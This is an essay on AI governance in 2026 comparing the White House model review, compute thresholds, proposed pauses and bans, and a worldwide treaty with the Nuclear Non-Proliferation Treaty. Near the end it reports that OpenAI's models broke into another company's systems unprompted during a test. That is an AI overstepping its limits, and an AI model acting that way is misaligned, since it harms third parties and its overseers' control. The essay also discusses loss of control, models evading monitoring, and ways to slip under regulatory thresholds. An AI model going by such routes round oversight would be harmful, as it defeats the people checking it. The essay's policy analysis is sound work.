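On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a federal review of advanced models. *White House Convenes AI Giants for Closed-Door Meeting* (Gao, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Yicai, reports that a developer gives the government and selected partners access to a model up to 30 days before its public release, and that models qualify based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order calls the scheme voluntary and says nobody may treat it as a licensing system.

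The White House review leaves out open models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. That probably means models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and perhaps not those from Meta or SpaceX. Nvidia, which publishes weights, is exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption. According to Gao, the administration's advisers told companies that the exemption applied for now, so it could end.

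The leading companies have little freedom to refuse the government. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst whom Gao quotes, says that a company cannot realistically decline once the White House considers its model a national security risk. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline.

The review combines the two views of risk in an odd way. It looks for hacking ability, which is mainly a misuse danger, but only in closed models, whose developers can still filter requests and ban users. An American company could publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 without showing it to anyone first. One good reason to test the leaders is that today's best closed model gives defenders an idea of what anyone will soon be able to download. That justifies testing closed models first but doesn't explain why open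 ones should go untested.

### What a line in computing power misses

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The 10^26 threshold that California and New York chose to identify frontier models therefore misses some of them.

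Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, points out that Kaplan's statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations. One such model is enough to bring a company under SB 53, but the reports and the framework concern only the company's frontier models. The commenter guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below that threshold. If so, Anthropic could legally have released Opus 4.8, one of the best models in the world in mid-2026, without the report that SB 53 requires for frontier models.

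Followers can slip under the line more easily, because they reach each level of ability later and training gets cheaper in the meantime. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a follower that arrives L months after the leader needs

leader's computation / g^(L/12)

Suppose a leader uses exactly 10^26 operations to create a dangerous capability, and a follower develops the same capability six months later. The computation needed to recognise images halved every nine months in the period Pilz and colleagues studied. At that rate, the follower needs about 6.3 × 10^25 operations. If methods improve sixfold a year instead, it needs about 4.1 × 10^25. In either case, the follower falls below the 10^26 threshold and has no duties.

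Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, could let a follower learn from a model far above SB 53's computing threshold while staying below it. The law counts the computation used for a model's original training and any fine-tuning, but its definition doesn't mention the computation used to train the model whose answers the developer copied.

Some capable followers' models fall below even the European threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per token of training text. Moonshot's first Kimi K2 model, released in July 2025, had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is about 30% of the European threshold and 3% of the American one. Kimi K3 is much larger and may well exceed the European threshold.

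Lawmakers could lower the thresholds, but they would have to keep doing so, and each time they would catch more harmless models. Starting in January 2027, a California agency must recommend every year whether to update the definitions. SB 53 requires the agency to ensure that they apply to models and developers at the frontier, so even perfect updates would leave out every follower.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure. Developers would set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, and commit not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so a lower loss means a better model.

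Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model learns to solve problems. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could create new risks.

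Anthropic proposes limits based on what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of AI development they carry out, with independent evaluators inside the companies. Limits on what models can do would suit followers as well as leaders, since a test of hacking or biology gives the same result regardless of how much the model cost to train. Limits on how much AI development models carry out would apply almost entirely to leaders. But these tests require an existing model, so a regulator can't tell before training starts whether a company will cross a limit. Computing power is a poor measure of danger, but developers can calculate it in advance, so it makes sense as a first filter alongside capability tests.

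### Asking for a brake

The proposals go beyond reporting. The mildest is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. Its signatories, who include Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures at first and another 90 soon afterwards.

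Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement doesn't yet call for a slowdown. It also sets no limit and doesn't mention open weights. But it is about AI that automates AI research, so any rule that came out of it would apply first to the companies furthest along, which are largely the signatories' own employers. Mowshowitz quotes an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google.

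Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the statement plays down the danger. He says experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or above 90%, and that a bridge would be closed at once if engineers were that divided over its safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the statement understates the danger, but thinks a blunter one would have attracted less support. Because the statement is vague, though, its signatories have asked for a brake without agreeing on when to use it.

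### Banning superintelligence in one country

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and begun reviewing models. A company that broke the ban would face dissolution, and a person would face up to 20 years in prison, which the summary compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

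The bill defines superintelligence broadly. Its definition includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, whereas most people use the word for AI that far exceeds human performance. It also includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On a strict reading, the best models of late 2026 might already be close to meeting this definition.

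The bill's words about easy modification would make developers of open-weight models answerable for what those models could become in other people's hands. OpenAI took the same approach in its worst-case test of gpt-oss. The bill would also ban what it calls precursor characteristics, which include, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. A follower's model could be able to help design such weapons years before anyone built a superintelligence. So although the bill's title and pause come from the frontier view, its list of precursors would also bind followers, but only American ones.

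The bill could not bind Z.ai or Moonshot directly, but would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

### Banning it everywhere

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a treaty that binds every country. They believe any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, including its builders. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a supplement to the book, they argue that a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat.

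Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on what governments believe. Suppose a ruler values dominating the world at 1, the present situation at 0.6 and extinction at 0. If the ruler thinks superintelligence has a 95% chance of bringing dominance and a 5% chance of killing everyone, building it has an expected value of 0.95. That is higher than 0.6, so the ruler builds it. If the chances are reversed, the expected value is only 0.05, so the ruler signs the treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some government might gamble in the first case, but they think the evidence supports odds much closer to the second.

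The proposed ban does not depend on persuading everyone. It calls for monitoring and accepts that signatories might have to use military force against a country that pressed ahead with banned AI development. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

Of all the proposals, this treaty relies most heavily on the frontier view, because its premise is that a single superintelligence anywhere would kill everyone. It binds followers as firmly as leaders, since on that premise it makes no difference whether a careful American company or a careless follower builds the first one. The treaty would do much less about misuse. A model like GLM-5.3 is nowhere near a superintelligence, so its developer could keep publishing weights until its models approached the treaty's limit.

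### Deterring great powers and denying everyone else

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) divide the problem by actor. They expect great powers to deter one another, because any state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which could mean anything from covert interference with a training run to an attack on a data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI states. The deterrent would apply whether the state lost control of its AI or kept control and used it against others.

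Hendrycks and colleagues propose denying terrorists and small pariah states access to advanced AI. Governments would track advanced chips as they track uranium, developers would protect model weights from theft, and companies would screen out malicious users. They also want states to compete by making chips at home and adopting AI in the economy and armed forces.

The strategy addresses both views of risk, using deterrence against the builders and denial against the spread of dangerous capabilities. But neither fits a company like Z.ai, which isn't a rogue actor and isn't bidding for world domination by publishing a hacking model. The release still gives rogue actors what the strategy tries to deny them, and chip tracking and secure data centres don't help once the weights are public. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that open-weight AI increases the danger and say that countries would have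 to coordinate. In practice, China would have to restrain its own companies, and threatening sabotage seems a poor way to persuade it.

### Who is bound

| Instrument | Where the line runs | Whom it binds most | Open weights | Main view of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Leaders | Same duties as closed models | Frontier |
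| SB 315 | Modelled on the other two, with yearly audits | Leaders | No special rule reported | Frontier |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Leaders and larger followers | Full duties above the line | Mostly frontier |
| White House review | Secret level of hacking ability | Three or so American leaders | Exempt | Misuse, but only at the frontier |
| Pacing the Frontier | None yet; concerns automated AI research | Leaders | Not mentioned | Frontier |
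| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human-level ability, or precursors such as help with weapons | American leaders first, then American followers | Covers models that are easy to modify | Frontier, with some misuse |
| Worldwide treaty | Superintelligence | Leaders first, then everyone | No separate rule | Frontier |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Bids for dominance; access by rogue actors | Great powers, and anyone who spreads AI to rogue actors | An added danger | Both |

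Rules about building AI systems mostly bind leaders, who build each new kind first, and rules about spreading them mostly bind followers, as long as leaders don't release their best weights. Amodei's proposed limits on chips and distillation, for example, would hold back followers, while the mandatory testing he wants would apply to both groups. Rules that protect weights from theft are an exception, because they restrict spreading but fall mainly on leaders, whose weights are most worth stealing.

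A universal ban binds the leaders first. If the best follower is six months behind, it can keep working for about six months after the leader has to stop. Then both are at the limit and the lead is gone. Followers should therefore find such a ban easier to accept than leaders do, the reverse of the bargain in the nuclear treaty.

Nothing in force would stop a follower from publishing a model that helps people carry out attacks, apart from the Commission's power to withdraw models from one market. The closest instruments are the American bill, which has not passed, and a denial strategy that its supporters wrote with terrorists and pariah states in mind.

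### Giving up the lead

Opponents of a pause in one country usually say it would hand the lead to China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports this fear among American companies and policymakers and notes that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap. Casar told reporters that some people in the tech industry had made the same objection to a mandatory domestic pause.

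The measured lags make this a serious objection to the Sanders and Casar bill. Most estimates put followers two to ten months behind. If the new agency took a year to write its rules, the pause would outlast the lead by nearly all of these estimates. Chinese developers would then be at the frontier, outside the reach of the law that had stopped everyone else. Having no new American models to copy would probably slow but not stop them.

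The objection is weaker against a short pause. OpenAI stopped training models for a time after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios, and kept its place among the leaders. The objection also has little force against "Pacing the Frontier", which asks for an international arrangement because no company or country wants to slow down alone. And it assumes that the lead is worth having. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the winner of the race dies with everybody else, though an American pause wouldn't save anyone either unless others joined it.

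### Protecting the companies already ahead

Denial has a different drawback in that it can entrench the incumbents. If governments restrict chips, distillation and the publication of weights, the companies that already have the best models keep them and lose their cheapest competitors. Gao reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued that early limits on open models would leave the market to a few closed giants. All three gain from open models, just as Anthropic and OpenAI gain from restrictions, so self-interest doesn't show which side is right.

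Secrecy can have the same effect. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes this argument against the White House review. Large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were mostly absent when officials previewed them. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still secret on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Open-source developers may not mind while they are exempt, but if the exemption ends, they will have to meet a standard that their largest competitors have known about for months.

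This is a good argument for publishing the rules and applying the same capability test to everyone, but a weaker one for letting anyone publish a model that could help start a pandemic. Competition makes AI cheaper and gives customers more choice, but a rule that covered only the most dangerous capabilities would not affect most of that competition.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

A universal ban avoids both problems because nobody gains or keeps a lead. But it works only if each side can verify that the others are complying. The usual plan is to monitor large clusters of chips, which are expensive, hard to hide and made by few companies.

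Kaplan's disclosure makes this look harder. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 of them for 100 days, and inspectors could probably find a site of that size. If better methods divided the computation needed by six each year, about 4,800 chips would be enough after one year and about 800 after two. backslashN worries that unmonitored computing power may already be close to dangerous, which would undermine agreements that rely on counting chips.

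This worry is partly premature, because the Claude models that used under 10^26 operations are far from superintelligent and nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take. A company also needs many more chips for the experiments that come before training. But the computation needed to reach a given capability is clearly falling, which makes a treaty easier to violate later. The treaty could slow this decline by also restricting research into better training methods, but inspectors would find that much harder to police, because satellite images can't reveal a few people working on a new idea.

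Verification is more promising for companies that are already known. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing work and disclose what share of it goes into making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and the largest part of the rest goes to serving customers. They argue the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to deceive the auditors.

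That would make it possible to check a slowdown among the leaders without shutting down their businesses. It would not detect a company that did not declare some of its chips, or a follower that never joined. An agreement could start with the few companies that have the most computing power, because they are the easiest to check and the closest to the line. The followers would then have to be brought in before their lag runs out, which most estimates put at less than a year.

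## The nuclear treaty that exempted the leading powers

An AI agreement that began with the leading companies would do the opposite of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the best-known bargain in arms control. The NPT let the five countries that had already tested a nuclear bomb keep their weapons and forbade every other member to acquire any. A treaty like this is an attractive model for AI if followers are the main danger, but if leaders are, it would exempt the companies that pose the most risk.

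### What the treaty requires

The NPT counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China met that deadline, China by little more than two years. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons.

The five may have nuclear weapons, but Article I forbids them to hand these weapons to anyone, or to help or encourage other countries to make them. Article II forbids all other members to make or receive nuclear weapons, and Article III requires those members to accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise in Article VI that every member, including the five, will negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline or penalty.

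The ban covers every nuclear explosive, even one meant for digging a canal, because a peaceful device would also work as a weapon. Article V instead promises members without nuclear weapons a share in the benefits of any peaceful explosions.

### The taboo on using nuclear weapons

The NPT does not stop the five from using their weapons. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) argues that a taboo against using nuclear weapons first has helped to stop them. As she defines it, the taboo applies to the countries that have the weapons as much as to anyone. She distinguishes the taboo, which is a belief that first use would be wrong, from the fact that nobody has used the bomb in war since 1945.

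Deterrence works through fear of retaliation. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, called it an explanation of non-use that is "either wrong or incomplete". Her best evidence is that nuclear powers have not used nuclear weapons even against enemies without them, as when the United States fought in Vietnam. That example is imperfect because North Vietnam had two nuclear-armed allies. The 1991 war against Iraq, which had no such allies, is a clearer one, and Tannenwald's later book of the same name also examines it.

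A taboo also differs from a habit, because breaking a habit involves no sense of wrongdoing, though Tannenwald thinks years of non-use helped create the nuclear taboo. If countries avoided nuclear weapons only by convention, one country's attack would free the others to follow, whereas under a taboo they would condemn the attack and still refrain. Tannenwald concedes that the nuclear taboo is more fragile than the incest taboo, which survives many violations.

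Scott Sagan, another political scientist, thinks "tradition" is a better word than "taboo". He argues that leaders held back mostly out of prudence, including a fear of setting a precedent that others might use against them. Tannenwald replies that leaders talked about a taboo and felt obliged to respect it. This is some evidence for a taboo, but politicians often present prudence as principle. Nobody has broken the prohibition since 1945, so nobody knows whether other countries would react as Tannenwald expects. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a later article on why countries do not use the bomb, describes an "impressive, if contested" body of evidence that moral norms affect public attitudes less than scholars had thought. It also argues that this research separates moral and self-interested reasons too sharply.

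The dispute matters for AI because it affects what would make developers hold back. If restraint came mainly from prudence, AI developers would have to believe that a superintelligence threatened them personally. A public movement could restrain even developers who felt confident if restraint came mainly from revulsion.

### What the exemption achieved

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2026, nine countries had them, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures reported in Europe Sun's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). The nine are the original five nuclear powers plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

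India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It is the only member known to have built its first bomb after joining, although others have tried. South Africa dismantled six bombs before it joined in 1991.

The treaty is only part of the reason nuclear weapons spread so slowly. They are hard to make, and countries such as West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. Tannenwald thinks technical difficulty slowed the spread at first and that policies and norms against proliferation mattered later. Still, four additional nuclear powers in almost sixty years is far fewer than Kennedy feared.

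The five have kept their side of the treaty less well. The number of warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 in January 2026, but none of the five has disarmed. AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* reports that SIPRI expects the decline to reverse as countries dismantle old weapons more slowly and deploy new ones faster. Non-nuclear members have long complained that the treaty made a temporary privilege permanent.

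In May 2026, the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under international safeguards. Iran was complaining about inequality, since two nuclear-armed countries had attacked one that had promised not to build the bomb.

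But the exemption was only one cause of the failure. Many countries wanted the conference to express concern that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock on a single regional issue, as happened in 2015 and 2022. Most members still say they support the treaty, so the exemption has weakened the treaty but not destroyed it.

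### Treaties that exempt nobody

Many countries lost patience with Article VI and wrote a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. In 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021. No nuclear-armed country has joined.

The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference closed on 4 December 2026. Members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration rejected nuclear deterrence as a fallacy and urged other countries to join. Members agreed more easily than those at the NPT conference, partly because none had nuclear weapons to give up. The NPT's exemption is unfair, but it brought in the nuclear powers, although France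 and China did not join until 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids every member, including the leading powers, to develop, produce or keep biological weapons. The United States could accept this more easily because it had already renounced such weapons in 1969 and had nuclear weapons to rely on. AI companies and governments want the most capable AI much more than President Nixon wanted biological weapons.

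The convention's great weakness is that it has no inspectors to verify compliance. The Soviet Union, which helped to draft it, secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing. Members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Inspection is also harder than for nuclear weapons, because a laboratory that makes biological weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines, whereas enriching uranium takes distinctive equipment.

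| Prohibition | What it forbids | Who is exempt | How others can check | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Acquiring nuclear weapons | Five countries | Inspections of the other members | Four more nuclear powers, three of which never joined |
| Nuclear taboo | Using nuclear weapons first | Nobody | A nuclear attack is obvious | No use in war since 1945 |
| 2017 ban treaty | Having or using nuclear weapons | Nobody | Inspections of members | No nuclear power has joined |
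| Biological Weapons Convention | Developing or having biological weapons | Nobody | No inspectors | Large-scale Soviet cheating |

Inspectors for an AI treaty with no exemptions could probably find large training runs, but research into better training methods would be as hard for them to find as biological research.

### When an exemption for AI leaders would make sense

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the NPT as a model for AI, describing it as a treaty that united the great powers to keep nuclear material from terrorists. The treaty was mainly about governments. Its preamble, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, warns that proliferation "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war". Most of the countries it restricted were respectable and might have wanted a bomb for their own defence. Its closest counterpart in AI would restrict established companies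 such as Z.ai and Moonshot, not only terrorists and pariah states.

On the follower view, that could be a good bargain. Suppose that without a treaty, 25 developers would have dangerous models, and each developer would have a 0.1% chance a year of letting its model cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2.5% a year. A treaty that let five developers keep such models and stopped the other 20 from having them would reduce that to about 0.5%.

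The leaders would need duties like those in Article I. They could not publish the weights of such models, and they would have to prevent theft and distillation. The followers would want something in return, perhaps guaranteed access to the leaders' models for medicine and other civilian work. Article V similarly promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without giving them the explosives.

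Choosing whom to exempt would be harder than in 1968. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when it was published, so a cut-off date two or three months later could have exempted Moonshot too. The NPT could keep a fixed list because a bomb from 1967 still deters enemies today. An AI model loses its value much sooner, so the exempt companies would insist on the right to keep building better ones.

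That right makes an exemption dangerous on the frontier view. Suppose any developer that builds a superintelligence has a 50% chance of losing control of it, and that losing control would kill everyone. A treaty that stops only the followers would still allow the developers closest to building a superintelligence to do so. If one of them did, the chance of catastrophe would still be 50%.

One reply is that leaders would be more careful with nobody close behind, as the race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests. Extra care would reduce the risk if AI is dangerous because developers hurry, but not if they couldn't control a superintelligence however long they took. If several leaders were exempt, they could also race one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the NPT.

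*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, which argues for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, also cites the nuclear record as encouragement. It notes that there has been no large-scale nuclear war in more than eighty years and suggests that a similar delay might be enough for superintelligence. It adds that even North Korea has never used its bombs, because it knows nobody would win. North Korea is a good example of restraint in using a weapon but a poor one for a ban on building, because it built the bomb. If building a superintelligence were fatal, a single country that built one would be enough to cause the catastrophe.

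### How AI differs from the bomb

A bomb does not act by itself. The five nuclear powers can keep thousands of warheads in storage, and American officials added electronic locks in the 1960s to prevent unauthorized launches. A country can therefore have the bomb without breaking the taboo on using it.

An AI company can hardly have a model without using it, because it has to run the model to test or improve it. During one such test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems without being told to. A company could keep an untested superintelligence switched off, but then it would have little reason to build one. The NPT's compromise, in which leaders keep the dangerous technology but refrain from using it, is therefore much less reassuring for AI.

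Released weights are also easy to copy. When North Korea broke with the NPT, the world gained one more nuclear power, and that country still had to make the material for every bomb. When a follower publishes a model, everyone with enough computing power can use it. Suppose 20 followers agree to keep a dangerous capability private and each has a 95% chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 keep it private is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one publishes it. The NPT has a good record, with four exceptions in almost sixty years, but a rule against publishing dangerous weights could fail after a single exception.

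Letting a few developers have advanced AI is less safe than letting a few states have nuclear weapons, because AI can act by itself. A treaty that stops nearly all followers may also not be enough, because model weights are so easy to copy.

### Whether leaders who keep building can make a taboo stick

Almost every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, while those five still had tens of thousands of warheads. The other countries accepted this double standard largely out of self-interest, since a country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours don't have them either. China could similarly decide that it does not want anyone to publish a model that helps start a pandemic, even if American companies keep such models for themselves.

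A taboo can also develop without the leaders' help. In the 1950s, many American officials expected the bomb to become just another weapon. Tannenwald argues that the taboo grew against the wishes of the US government, through pressure from protesters, non-nuclear countries and the United Nations, with some help from Soviet propaganda. When President Nixon talked to his adviser Henry Kissinger in 1972 about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam, both knew that other people's beliefs constrained them, whether or not they shared those beliefs. A taboo might likewise constrain AI leaders who disliked it.

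Tannenwald also gives some of the reasons for doubt. She argues that the United States cannot make nuclear weapons acceptable for itself and unacceptable for everyone else, because a country that exempts itself lacks the moral authority to persuade others. The taboo depends on people feeling that "we" do not do such things. An AI company cannot credibly say that about superintelligence while it is trying to build it.

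The NPT's success does not refute this objection, because the treaty relies less on shame than on inspections, alliances and the threat of sanctions. When India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, crowds in both countries celebrated. The moral prohibition on using the bomb is stronger than the one on having it, and the leading powers have followed the prohibition on use themselves.

Leaders could therefore probably enforce a rule against followers for a time, by controlling chips and offering access to their models. They are much less likely to create a taboo on building uncontrollable AI while they keep moving towards it themselves. Followers would see the rule as protection for the leaders' position, and some would be proud to break it.

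Leaders have a better chance of establishing prohibitions that they follow themselves. Anthropic could credibly support a taboo on publishing the weights of models that can help start a pandemic, because it doesn't publish its own models' weights. The taboo would have to stop developers from publishing, since it probably wouldn't deter anyone who wants to start a pandemic with a downloaded model. Tannenwald thinks terrorists would not respect the nuclear taboo either, and might even enjoy breaking it.

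For loss of control, the best counterpart to the nuclear taboo may be a ban on some uses of AI inside the leading companies, such as letting models design their successors without close human oversight. Tannenwald expects banning the use of nuclear weapons to be easier than banning the weapons themselves. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for such research is a very small step toward a ban on use. Unlike a nuclear attack, a breach of this ban could go unnoticed outside the company, so enforcing it would require inspectors inside the leading companies. Under the NPT, by contrast, most inspectors go to countries without nuclear weapons.
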